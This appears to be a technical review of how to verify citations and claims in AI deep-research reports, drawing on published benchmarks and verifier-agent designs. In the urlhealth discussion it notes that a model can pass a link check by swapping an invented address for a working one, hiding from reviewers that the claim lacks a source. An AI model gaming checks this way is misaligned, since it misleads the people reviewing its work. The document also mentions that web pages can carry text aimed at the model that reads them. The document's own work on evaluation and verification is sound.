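The paper's abstract gives 53,090 addresses for the ten systems, but the counts listed for them add up to 23,269. Code could find this mismatch by recomputing the sum, but it couldn't explain it. The larger figure probably covers all 23 systems in the original collection, of which the study analyzed ten.

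The study's remedy is urlhealth, an 83-line tool that sorts web addresses into live, dead, likely hallucinated and unknown. Three models could call it while answering 435 of the questions and then replace bad addresses. The share of failed addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another table in the paper lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely hallucinated, which doesn't fit the 0.6%, perhaps because the table includes addresses that the model proposed and then dropped. A further 10% to 20% of addresses stayed unknown, often because sites block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unknown addresses in a real browser, 89% led to a working page or to a site that was running but blocked access. Results also depend on the model using the tool. GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses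 that the tool had already flagged, and 48 hallucinated ones remained after as many as 14 rounds.

A model can pass this tool's check by replacing an invented address with a working one that it finds afterwards. The replacement hides a useful sign from reviewers that the claim may have no source at all. The experiment measured whether the addresses worked, not whether the new pages supported the claims. Letting the writer cite only pages in the retrieval log would be safer, and Rao and colleagues also suggest this as a next step.

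References to books and articles often have no web address, so code has to match titles and authors against a catalogue, and a misspelling or a gap in the catalogue can keep a real reference from matching. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a model with web search rechecked 75 references that the automatic check had classed as hallucinated and found that 8 were real. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) allows for such errors by counting only the increase in the rate of unmatched references since before language models. That works for a large body of papers, but it can't show whether a particular reference is real, so someone should look for the work by hand before calling it invented.

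### Restating claims as tests

Code can check more than sums if it is given an exact statement of what a claim compares. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATest, a library built for this purpose. For each research claim, a model writes a declaration that names the table cells to compare, the relation between them, the cases the claim covers and the allowance for rounding. Fixed code then makes the comparison and returns "holds", "violated" or "inconclusive".

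For example, one machine-learning paper states that its method trains 8.4 times faster than a rival. The declaration points to the two training times in the paper's own table, 5,128.3 and 592.1. Their ratio is 8.66, and rounding can't explain the difference. A reader would notice the error only by doing the division. The paper's authors confirmed it, and a second paper's authors confirmed a similar one. The check is inconclusive for a reported gain of 21.8 points, calculated as 79.1 minus 57.3, because both figures are rounded and the true gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9.

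To test the checker, He and colleagues planted 553 errors in tables from two papers by changing numbers so that a comparison in the claim no longer held. The checker found all of them. Two model judges received the same evidence, with the comparisons spelled out. One found 342 errors (61.8%), and the other, which had a calculator, found 319 (57.7%). The calculator made little difference because the judge used it on only 44 of 504 sets of evidence, and most of those runs then hit a length limit.

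The judges were better at spotting false claims than these figures suggest. A judge got credit only for citing a comparison that the planted error had affected. In 127 of its 211 misses, the judge without a calculator correctly rejected the claim because of a different comparison. Counting those, it rejected the false claim for 469 of the 553 errors, or 85%. But it was less consistent than the checker, giving the same verdict in all five runs on only 396 of the 504 sets.

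The checker's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. The checker started from a declaration that already stated the claim correctly, so the test measured its arithmetic, not whether anyone had understood the sentence. All 553 errors are variations on two papers' tables. The only other material was one engineering helper, a short piece of code with three planted errors, all of which both judges also found. No method raised a false alarm, but there were only 19 correct cases, and a checker with a 15% false-alarm rate would raise none in that many about one time in twenty.

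The checker cannot decide most claims. He and colleagues tried ARATest on 243 claims from 33 research records. They obtained a faithful declaration tied to evidence for 54 of them (22.2%), and the checker reached a decision on 40 (16.5%), of which 32 held and 8 did not. If it decided the same share of claims in the invented water report, it would decide 33 of 200. That estimate may be too high, because He and colleagues designed the library's comparisons around these same 243 claims, and fewer claims about councils and contracts can be checked against a table of numbers.

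The declarations are a weak point too, since a declaration that leaves out a hard case will pass. In a trial with fewer types of comparison, AI reviewers accepted only 18 of 24 declarations, and most of the rejected ones had changed the claim. It still makes sense to use code for claims that reduce to recorded numbers, because code took under 2 seconds per check and the judges took 15 or more. The other five-sixths of the claims need another kind of check.

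### How records go wrong

Of the eight claims that failed in ARATest, four failed because of problems in the original papers or their data, and four because of errors in the records, which an AI tool had compiled from the finished papers. The tool had swapped two column headings in one table, turned two hedged claims into strict ones, and presented its own analysis as a claim from the paper. He and colleagues want agents to write the declaration when they make the claim, with the tables at hand, but they haven't tested whether this works better.

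Code can catch some late entries by comparing times. If the team first opened a page after the writer drafted the sentence that cites it, the citation was added afterwards, even if the row looks complete. The tools have to record these times, because an agent that fills in a row late could also backdate it.

A row can also be accurate but lack context. Suppose the line before the quoted sentence in the invented minutes is "The company's representative made the following points." The quotation check passes because the words are verbatim, but the company said them, not the councillors. Short excerpts also cause trouble for agents. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model that saw only part of each source. Sources supported 45% of its cited claims when the model saw 400 characters of each, and 58% when it saw 1,500. The record should therefore link to the whole saved page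 and show the text around each passage.

Pages also change or disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by the Pew Research Center that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible. Changes to a page that stays online are harder to notice because the page still passes the existence check. Suppose the newspaper corrects its decimal point a week after the researcher reads the article. A checker who then opens the page will find 1.2% and may think the researcher made up the 12%. Comparing the saved copy with the live page shows that the researcher copied the figure correctly and the newspaper had it wrong.

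Shortly before publication, code can fetch every cited page again and search it for the recorded passage. This is more useful than comparing hashes of whole pages, because even a new advertisement changes the hash. In the invented case, the search for the 12% sentence would fail, and the team would have a reason to open the signed contract.

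## Checking each claim against its source

Judging whether passages support 200 claims takes a lot of reading, and benchmarks usually use a model judge. Whether a person or a model does it, the steps are to split the text into claims, decide which claims need a citation, match citations to claims, open each source, and give a verdict. Every step involves choices that can change the final percentage by more than the difference between two competing systems.

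### Splitting the text

The method goes back to FActScore (2023), which broke a text into "atomic facts" and measured the share supported by a reliable source such as Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) replaced the fixed source with web searches. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes three later methods. VeriScore left out opinions and other statements that can't be checked, FIRE kept searching until it could decide a difficult claim, and VeriFastScore handled claims in batches to save time. EAVer itself searches once for several related claims.

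The invented water report contains this sentence: "The council renewed the supply contract in 2019, extended it to 2041 and dropped its demand for new meters because the company had promised to replace the lead pipes." The cited council minutes record the renewal, the new end date, the dropped demand and the promise, but nothing in them connects the promise with the dropped demand.

| How the checker splits the sentence | Supported | Score |
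|---|---|---|
| One claim: the whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Five claims: four events and the reason | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Four claims: the events only | 4 of 4 | 100% |

All three rows use the same sentence and source. The split into five is the most useful because it shows an editor exactly which words to cut. The split into four is dangerous because breaking the sentence at its verbs is the obvious method, yet it drops the "because", which may be what the resident cares about most.

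Qualifiers get lost in the same way. "The company reports that leaks fell by 30%" is a claim about what the company reports, so a checker who shortens it to "leaks fell by 30%" is testing a claim the report didn't make. Each claim also has to make sense by itself, so "it runs to 2041" should become "the supply contract runs to 2041".

Tools differ widely in how they split text into claims. Zheng and colleagues compared each tool's claims with those people had marked in the same texts, using a score that falls for both missed and extra claims. On one test set, EAVer scored 74 out of 100 and FActScore 31. A match required similar wording, so a tool that splits more finely than the annotators did loses points without necessarily making a mistake. Still, support rates from different tools aren't comparable, so a comparison of two versions of an agent team should use the same splitter for both.

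### Which claims need a citation, and which citation is theirs

A report doesn't need a source for "a contract is a legal agreement" or for an opinion that it presents as one. Sums are a borderline case. If the report cites the three contract prices and then adds them up, getting the total right matters more than giving it a fourth citation. The people who set up the check should write down beforehand which claims are exempt, because exempting an unsourced claim afterwards improves the score.

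Matching citations to claims is hard because writers sometimes use a citation at the end of a paragraph to support only the last sentence, and sometimes to support the whole paragraph. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences, each with one claim, and a single citation at the end to a page that supports only the last claim. If the citation covers only the last sentence, the paragraph has one supported claim and three uncited ones. If it covers the whole paragraph, all four claims are cited, but the page doesn't support three of them. One in four claims is supported under either reading, but the share of claim–citation pairs in which the source supports the claim is 100% under the first and 25% under the second.

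Several citations can also support a claim jointly. "The town pays different companies for supply and treatment" might cite both contracts, each of which names one company. A judge who takes the citations one at a time will reject both. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which describes a research agent that combines evidence from several sources, argues that the citation check in DeepResearch Bench can understate the accuracy of claims that no single page covers in full. The fix is to show the judge all the pages cited for a claim together, then ask which of them support part of it.

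### Reading the source and giving a verdict

The checker should read the copy that the team saved during its research and, where possible, all of it, because the sentence that limits a claim may be far from the one that supports it. "Supported" and "unsupported" are too few verdicts for most purposes. These invented examples use five:

| Claim in the report | What the cited page contains | Verdict |
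|---|---|---|
| The treatment contract ends in 2033 | The same end date | Supported |
| The company must replace 2% of the pipes a year and publish the results | The 2% duty, but no duty to publish | Partly supported |
| The town pays for metering by the household | A flat annual fee | Contradicted |
| The council received three bids in 2019 | An account of the renewal without the number of bids | Not found |
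| The company made a profit of €300,000 in 2024 | Unknown: the page won't load and there is no saved copy | Could not check |

Each verdict requires a different response. A contradicted claim is probably wrong and needs correcting. A claim marked "not found" may be true and need only a better source. A page that won't load should be tried again.

Wu and colleagues give the model judge in CompareDR rules that work equally well for people. A source that supports only one part of a claim gives partial support. The judge may combine evidence from several sources but may not fill in a missing premise. It must preserve dates, conditions and denominators, and a figure measured under different conditions doesn't contradict the claim. For example, if the report gives a household price of €1.90 per cubic metre and the page gives €1.60 for factories, the verdict is "not found". A failed download doesn't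 count as a contradiction either. The judge must also ignore any instructions inside the report or its sources, since a web page can contain text written to influence the model that reads it.

Their judge returns two verdicts for each claim, one on the citation and one on the fact. The citation verdict may use only the sources that the report cited, while the fact verdict may use any evidence supplied. If a checker finds a good source that the report didn't cite, that source counts only toward the fact verdict. Without this rule, a checker tends to accept a useless citation because it recognizes the claim as true.

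### Working out recall and precision

Suppose all 200 claims in the invented report need a citation. A checker finds 40 with no citation, 30 with a citation that doesn't support them, and 130 with sources that support them. The report has 180 citations, and 144 of them support the claim they are attached to.

citation recall = supported claims / claims that need a citation = 130 / 200 = 65%

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations = 144 / 180 = 80%

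Some claims have two citations, so there are more citations than cited claims. The 30 unsupported claims have one useless citation each. The 130 supported claims have the other 150 citations, six of which add no support.

Of the report's 200 claims, 70 have no support that the reader can check. A reader who checks only citations could easily conclude that four-fifths of the report is sound, because four out of five citations hold up and precision leaves out the 40 uncited claims. A report with ten excellent citations and 190 uncited claims would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%.

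The earlier choices affect both figures. If 20 of the uncited claims are sums of cited numbers and the rules exempt sums, recall rises to 130/180, or 72%. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to evaluate long answers to scientific questions, describes a benchmark in which a partly supporting citation counts towards precision, while recall requires full support. If 10 of the 30 failed claims were partly supported, precision would rise to 154/180, or 86%, and recall would stay at 65%. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) grades how well each source supports its claim, then reports both the average grade and the share with full support. The share is easier to interpret, because a report full of half-supported claims can have the same average as one that mixes sound claims with invented ones.

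The names of the metrics also vary. *DeepTRACE* (2025), for instance, uses "citation accuracy" for what is called precision here. It helps to check the denominators before comparing two percentages.

### A test of fourteen models

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most pessimistic recent assessment of real systems' citations. The team, from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave 14 models web search and research questions from a pool of 130. The pool came from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a collection of questions with hard-to-find answers. A program then extracted each sentence with its citations, without using a model.

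Each pair of sentence and source went through three checks. The first tested whether the link returned a readable page. In the second, a model judge decided whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence. In the third, called the fact check, a model judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page.

| Models | Queries that produced valid citations | Link works | Page is relevant | Passes fact check |
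|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (5) | 83–97% | 97–99% | 84–96% | 52–77% |
| OpenAI (4) | 100% | 97–100% | 87–94% | 39–59% |
| Google (2) | 90–100% | 94–95% | 81–83% | 45–49% |
| Open models (3) | 17–40% | 81–100% | 61–69% | 24–51% |

For the eleven frontier models, over 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims passed the fact check. Someone who clicks on a few links and sees pages on the right topic therefore learns very little about whether those pages contain the claims. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 54.2%.

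Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches or page visits) an agent could make before it had to write.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 passes fact check | Claude Opus 4.6 passes fact check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

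Onweller and colleagues summarize this as an average drop of about 42%, by which they mean percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 62 points and Opus 4.6 lost 22. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Opus 4.6 lost 28%, an average of 53%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages mixes up which page each fact came from.

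### How far to trust those figures

The fact check measures whether the page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A claim scored 0 if the page contradicted it, if the page lacked it, or if the judge was uncertain, and the published results don't separate these cases. So a pass rate of 48% doesn't mean that 52% of the claims were false, or even that the pages contradicted them.

A limit on page length may have made the fact check even stricter. For the relevance check, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, about 800 words. That is usually enough to recognize the topic, but it could easily miss a single clause in a long contract. The paper mentions no such limit for the fact check. Its pseudocode passes the same page content to both checks, but that doesn't settle whether the limit applied to both. If it did, many claims would have failed only because their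 evidence was further down the page.

The extraction program uses the broad rule for closing citations, so an uncited sentence inherits the next citation in its passage. Some sentences will fail because that citation was only for a later sentence. The rule could also produce part of the decline with research depth, if reports based on more research have longer passages between citations.

People reviewed 50 to 100 of the fact-check judge's verdicts to align it with human judgment. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge. Even if they had agreed on 90 out of 100 verdicts, the true rate could be about six points higher or lower. But an error of constant size would shift all the models' scores equally, so the decline would remain. A better explanation for the decline would be something that increases with depth, such as the length of the source documents.

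The samples also look smaller than 130 questions suggests. Success rates of 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions per model, but they match 25 and 29 successes out of 30. The depth experiment has no published claim counts, but several of the Opus 4.6 rows fit totals of 40 to 50. For example, 30 of 49 gives the 61.2% at 50 calls. With totals that small, a result near 60% has a margin of about 14 points either way, so the small differences from 50 calls onwards mean little.

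GPT-5.4's final figure of 16.7% is odd for another reason and may well be an outlier. In the main test, where the frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 passed 47.7% of the time. In the depth experiment, it never got above 37.2% with a limit of 70 or more calls. Without the final figure, its score still falls by half, mostly between 2 and 10 calls.

A report written after two tool calls also contains different claims from one written after 150. It is probably shorter and stays close to the one or two pages the agent read. In the experiment, deeper research came with a lower share of supported citations, but that doesn't show that reading more made the models worse at reporting the same facts. A fairer test would compare support for the same claims in reports written at several research depths. Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern with web addresses, where systems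 that cited more didn't make fewer errors per citation, so the general direction is plausible.

The gap between relevance and support is the most reliable finding, because it appears in all 14 models and both checks used the same fetched pages. The exact levels of each are much less certain.

### Why another benchmark found 78% to 94%

*DeepResearch Bench* has its own citation measure, called FACT, and its results look far better. A model extracts each statement together with its cited address and merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page. A tool fetches the page text, and a model judge decides whether the page supports the statement. FACT then reports two numbers:

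citation accuracy = the average over all tasks of (supported pairs / all pairs)

effective citations = supported pairs in all tasks / number of tasks

Thirteen of the sixteen systems in the 2025 paper had citation accuracy between 78% and 94%. The other three, all Perplexity search models, scored 39%, 49% and 74%. Among the dedicated research agents, Perplexity's led with 90%, followed by Grok's with 84%, Gemini's with 81% and OpenAI's with 78%.

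Errors by the FACT judge can't explain the gap. On 100 pairs, the judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. Correcting OpenAI's 78% for errors at those rates would change that figure by less than two points.

A more likely cause is how each method pairs statements with sources. FACT has a model pick out statements and their sources, which probably leaves out sentences with no clear citation, whereas the program in *Cited but Not Verified* assigns those sentences the next citation. The search limits also differed. FACT's tests capped ordinary search models at five rounds of searching where the product allowed a cap, while Onweller and colleagues required a minimum depth. With only two tool calls, their models scored 79% and 80%, close to many of the FACT results. But search depth can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's and Gemini's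 research agents had no cap of five searches and still reached about 80%. The questions, models and judges differed too, and nobody has run both methods on the same reports. Until somebody does, it is defensible to say either that about 80% of citations hold up or that about half do.

FACT's citation accuracy is a form of precision, so uncited claims don't lower it unless a report has no citations at all, in which case the task scores zero. The count of effective citations partly makes up for this, since a report with few citations gets a low count, but the count also rewards length and repetition. Gemini's agent averaged 111 effective citations per task and OpenAI's averaged 41, with similar accuracy. *A Tale of Two Graphs* objects that duplicated or low-quality sources can raise the count without making a report more reliable.

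Figures for the newest models are hard to compare with either set. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, from September 2026, omits FACT but gives citation-quality scores from ResearchRubrics: 67.3 for Claude's research product with Opus 5, 64.4 for ChatGPT's with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.7 for Gemini's with Gemini 3.7 Flash. These scores are percentages of weighted rubric points, not of supported claims. Each product scored higher overall, by as much as 32 points for Gemini, which suggests that citations remain a weak spot. FACT now uses GPT-5.4 Mini as its judge, so a new FACT score wouldn't be strictly comparable with the 2025 ones.

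### What a supported claim leaves open

Even if the team repaired the invented report until recall and precision were both 100%, the 12% price cut would remain, because the newspaper article supports it. As Meituan's team notes in the LongCat report, FACT alone doesn't establish that a source is authoritative or that a claim is true.

Sources differ in how close they are to the fact. The best evidence of the price is the signed contract, followed by the council's minutes and then a newspaper article, which depends on what the journalist saw. The order changes with the claim. A company's press release is good evidence of what the company promised, but poor evidence that it kept the promise. It helps to mark each source in the evidence record as the original document, a first-hand account or a retelling, and to look at every important claim that rests only on a retelling.

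More citations don't help if they all go back to one source. Suppose a regional news site, a consumer group and a blog all repeat the newspaper's 12%, and the writer cites all four, so the claim seems to have four sources. All four citations pass, and FACT would count four effective ones, because it merges repeated facts only when they come from the same address. But all four figures come from one journalist, who misplaced a decimal point. A checker can often recognize copies by their dates, links to an earlier article, identical phrases or, most tellingly, a shared mistake. Reworded copies without links are harder to spot. A checker can also ask how each publisher could have learned the figure, and count publishers with the same answer as one source.

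Facts also go out of date while the page that supports them stays the same. If the report gives "the current price" and cites the council's price list for 2023, the page supports the number but not the word "current". The checker should compare when the fact was true, when the page was published and when the agent read it. A recently updated page can still contain an old figure, so the publication date isn't enough. For prices, office-holders and laws, the checker should look for a newer source even if the cited page supports the claim.

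### Checking truth by independent search

To find out whether a claim is true, the checker has to look beyond the report's own sources. Searching for "12% water price cut 2019" will mostly turn up the newspaper and its copies. A neutral question, such as how the 2019 renewal changed the bulk price, is more likely to turn up the contract. It's best to write that question before opening the cited page and to look first for the document closest to the event. The price cut would get a citation verdict of "supported" and a factual verdict of "contradicted". If a claim is true but its citation is useless, the writer only has to replace the citation.

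*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework that rates both the quality and the factual correctness of reports, shows why it is useful to rate correctness separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for quality, but Manus, a commercial agent, had the highest share of correct statements, at 82.3%.

Searching separately for every claim can require many searches per text. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, SAFE ran about 107 searches per text, VeriFastScore, the earlier tool that used the fewest, ran about 16, and EAVer ran about 3. EAVer lists the claims, groups those about the same person, organization or event, and records its confidence in each. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it runs a focused search for the group, writes a short summary of the results and uses it to check every claim in the group. In the invented report, thirty claims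 about the supply contract might need only one or two searches.

EAVer was also more accurate than the other search tools, with macro-F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.74 on two test sets, compared with 0.71 and 0.69 for the best of the others. But it still accepted 42% of the unsupported claims in one set and 36% in the other. The same small model accepted about 89% before training, but the new rates are still far too high for a final check. The shortcuts also add risks, because high confidence can come from something false the model learned in training, and one bad page can cause wrong verdicts on a whole group of claims. For important claims, it is safer to force a search and require the original document.

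People also find this work hard. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts on claims from deep-research reports whose correct verdicts were already known. Experts working without help were right only 60.8% of the time. In a revised procedure, an automatic verifier that disagreed with the recorded verdict had to submit evidence, and an expert decided whether it justified a change. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy had risen to 90.9%. *DeepFact* reports that the project's own verifier reached 83.4% on the resulting benchmark, 14.3 points above the best earlier deep-research checker. Part of the experts' gain may come from seeing the same claims again, but the procedure is easy to copy. When two checkers disagree about a claim, each can produce the passage it relies on, and a third person can decide from the passages.

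## Adding verifier and critic agents

The citation check in the last section found 70 unsupported claims in the invented water report. Suppose the team finds good sources for 50 of them, leaving 20 of the report's 200 claims unsupported. Another manual check would take hours, so the obvious next step is to add a verifier, a critic or both to the team.

A well-known early critic was CriticGPT (2024), a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. A programmer can settle a dispute about a bug by running the code, but it is harder to settle whether a town has good terms in its water contracts, so how the roles are set up matters more there.

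### What each role receives, returns and can do

In the invented team, the two roles might look like this:

| | Verifier | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | One claim, the cited passage and a search tool | The whole draft, the resident's question and the evidence record |
| Returns | A verdict and the passage behind it | A list of weaknesses, each with a proposed change |
| Example | "The metering contract ends in 2030" is contradicted, because the contract gives 2035 | The report calls the terms good without giving any neighbouring town's price |
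| Power | Can block a claim | Can send the draft back once |

A reviewing agent can have the power to comment on work, send it back, or block it. A verifier can reasonably have more power than a critic because anyone can check its finding against the passage it relies on. A critic's objections are often matters of judgement, and a writer that has to satisfy all of them will produce a longer, more cautious report that may not be better.

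*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* gives its critic very little power. The research agent sends the critic its five best candidate questions but withholds its scores and ranking, so the critic can't simply endorse the favourite. The critic, which runs on a different model and can search the web, replies once, and the research agent then decides which points to adopt. A separate reviewer later reads the first draft, and the management agent passes on the review word for word so it can't soften the criticism.

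### Choices in the design

A checker can start with a fresh context or read the whole history of the work. A fresh context is usually better for checking a claim, because an agent that has just read the writer's reasoning may find it convincing and stop looking at the source. A critic needs more context, because it has to know what the resident asked to notice that the report left out the treatment contract.

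The checker can run on the writer's base model or on a different one. According to *Think More or Read More?* (2026), earlier work found that panels of different models did less harm when they revised answers than panels built on one model.

A checker that receives only the writer's evidence can judge whether that evidence supports a claim, but not whether the claim is true, so it will approve the claim of a 12% price cut. If the checker has its own search tool, it might find the signed contract.

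The team also needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest is a fixed number of rounds. Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, tests a rule that stops when the claims stop changing. His system, VerifyAgent, marks each claim about the scientific literature as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. After each round it calculates

change = modified claims / claims in the larger of the two versions

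and stops if the result is below 0.10. For the invented report, 14 modified claims out of 200 would give 0.07, so the discussion would end. VerifyAgent needed 8.3 model calls per hypothesis on average, compared with 19.5 for three fixed rounds.

The saving depended heavily on the set-up. Whenever the agents asked for clarification, they were told "I don't have additional context", and in 36 of 40 runs nothing changed after the first round. The figures for unresolved claims are more useful. More than 30% of the claims remained unresolved in 87.5% of runs after one fixed round and in 85% after three, so agents resolve very little by continuing to discuss the same evidence. The formula also leaves out added and deleted claims, so the measure could stay at zero even when a draft changed a great deal.

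Finally, the team needs a way to settle disputes over objections. Code can settle those about sums and quotations, and another agent can settle the rest, or a person if the claim is important. Letting the writer decide takes little extra work, but the writer can then ignore a correct objection.

### Checking evidence before giving a verdict

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes SAURON, a system that grades an agent's work against a rubric. An investigator agent searches the trace and the final files in small portions. When it finds something relevant, it proposes a claim and gives the exact location of the evidence. A separate checker then fetches the content from that location. Code compares exact values, and a model that receives only the claim and the passage judges claims that need interpretation. The checker returns rejected claims with a reason.

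Once the investigator has enough evidence, it proposes a verdict. A third component accepts the verdict only if the checked claims support it. In one task, a personal assistant had to update a spending report and said it had. The investigator found that Amazon purchases totaled $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the account data. The checker confirmed both figures, so the assistant failed the criterion.

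Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 2,586 criteria that people had already judged. Its F1, a score that falls with both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best rival system, and it cost 23% less. When they removed the claim checks, in which a second component checks the first, F1 fell by 0.03 and the cost fell by 40%. Removing the investigator's access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, about five times as much.

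These results come from personal-assistant tasks in a simulated environment, where a stored value often settles the question. No stored value can show whether the town has good terms, but a team can use the same procedure to check whether saved copies of its sources support its claims.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, divide the work further, among six model roles and a program that coordinates them:

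1. An extractor turns the finished work into claims and records which claims depend on which.
2. A compiler writes the checks each claim must pass. For the final result, it works from the original task without seeing the agent's answer, so the agent can't replace the task with an easier one.
3. A critic attacks the list of checks by describing a wrong result that would pass or a correct result that would fail.
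4. An "oracle" proposes a way to carry out each check, an executor carries it out, and a judger reviews the evidence.
5. The program combines the results into a verdict.

No model can award a pass, whatever its role, and a check that crashes or cannot be run never counts as a pass. The system issues a certificate that lists the claims, the checks and their results, so a person can inspect or repeat the checks.

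Sun and colleagues applied this to traces of five attempts at each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks with automated tests. For each task, the verifier had to pick a successful attempt without seeing the test results. It succeeded on 80 tasks, compared with 74 for a method that used the same model to score the attempts. The choice mattered only on the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, where the verifier succeeded on 30 and the scoring method on 24. With another model, the scoring method succeeded on about 28. Ties may also have helped the verifier, because a task counted as a success if any of the top-ranked attempts had passed the tests. A verifier that ranked all five attempts equally would have succeeded on all 36.

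The verifier can also work alongside an agent and report failed checks before the agent finishes. On 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, this raised the number solved from 63 to 73. The agent solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and 6 only without it. Using the verifier took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues left comparisons with equal computing power for future work.

The accuracy figures probably don't carry over to research reports, because much of the evidence came from running programs. In one case, the executor tried 4,083 arrays of numbers and found one that gave a wrong result in a program that had passed the benchmark's own tests. A claim like "the town now has better terms than its neighbours" can't be checked that way. Two of the rules do carry over, namely writing the requirements from the resident's question before reading the draft and never treating missing evidence as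 a pass.

### A loop of objections and revisions

*MAVEN* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives criticism a larger role. Several agents propose answers, a planner makes a plan, and other agents write and merge drafts. A Skeptic then questions the draft's facts, logic, causal claims and assumptions, a Responder defends it, and a Researcher checks the disputed claims. A Judge accepts the draft, sends it back for revision or orders a new plan. The loop runs for at most three rounds.

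The Researcher has no search tool. It checks claims against the model's recall of its training data, then stores them with their supposed evidence in a list that is kept even if the Judge orders a new plan. Errors in that recall can therefore remain in the list after replanning.

Yao and colleagues tested MAVEN on 300 questions from each of four sets with known answers. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the base model, the full system answered 23 more of the 1,200 questions correctly (about 2%) than the model alone. Its explanations improved much more, with a model judge scoring them an average of about 7 points higher out of 100. People who compared five systems also chose MAVEN's explanations most often.

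It's unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from the debate. On HaluEval, which accounted for six of the 23 extra correct answers, 96.3% of the questions bypassed the full loop. On StrategyQA, 71.7% of the questions went through the full loop, but the system got only two more right. When Yao and colleagues removed the repeated rounds, the remaining system did worse than the plain model on two of the sets, including StrategyQA, where it scored 76.67% compared with the plain model's 81.33%. Some of the loop's benefit may therefore come from correcting errors that the other agents introduced.

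In one example from Yao and colleagues, the question is whether goldfish are harder to care for than isopods, small crustaceans such as woodlice. The first draft correctly answered yes and gave sensible reasons. The Skeptic then asked for the precise biochemistry of the aquarium's nitrogen cycle, and the Judge rejected the draft until the writer added it. Yao and colleagues present this as an improvement. In a research report, though, each sentence added about the nitrogen cycle would be another claim that needed a source.

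### A verifier at every stage

Of the four systems, only PTAH, from *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research*, was tested on open-ended research reports. Its verifier reviews the plan, the research and the draft, using both fixed rules for things like the plan's format and a rubric that a model applies. The verifier returns faulty research to the researcher responsible and guides several revisions of the draft.

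The reported effect is very large:

| | With verifier | Without verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of 100 | Not stated | 68 |
| Citation accuracy | 87.5% | 30.3% |
| Supported citations per task | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Searches per task | 12.8 | 5.1 |

The rest of the system was fragile. Of the 32 failed runs, 14 broke down during planning because of parsing errors, repetitive output or incorrect tool calls, and the other 18 failed during research. The citation figures for runs without the verifier cover only the 68 finished reports.

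The verifier also led the researchers to search two and a half times as often, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from checking and how much from more research. WebThinker, a single agent with the same base model, reached a citation accuracy of 60.7% with only 5.9 searches, though it had about a quarter as many supported citations as the full PTAH system. So PTAH without its verifier was a weak baseline. Part of the gain probably also came from removing invalid addresses, which ordinary code can do.

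The planner, researchers and verifier all used Qwen3-32B. A larger Qwen model replaced the benchmarks' usual judges, and it may misread the same passages as the verifier and so score the reports too high.

### When the agents share a model

The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) explains that people separate the roles of writer and critic because a model that does both tends to confirm its own work. It also warns that agents in a team can reinforce one another's misconceptions. Eze objects more forcefully, arguing that running an advocate and a skeptic on the same model produces "self-critique with theatrics". Their prompts give them different jobs, but they draw on the same knowledge and are prone to the same errors.

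A related argument concerns information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a standard result called the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here Y is the correct answer, C is everything available to a single agent, and M is the messages a team produces from C. The inequality means the messages can't contain more information about the answer than C does. Similarly, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that no amount of discussion adds information about the answer if all the agents have the same evidence.

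Checking is still useful, because models often fail to use information they have been given, and a second reading can catch a misread date. But agents can't learn that the contract gives 1.2% by discussing the newspaper article, whether or not they share a model, so the team needs an agent that opens the contract.

Different models can also make the same mistake. Sun and colleagues repeated some of their checks with GPT-5.6 Terra instead of GPT-5.6 Luna. Terra corrected some of Luna's errors, but both models approved a repaired database after comparing it with the agent's own repair. Both also rejected a working video program because it imported a module that the task hadn't listed. Luna and Terra belong to the same family, so less closely related models might have done better.

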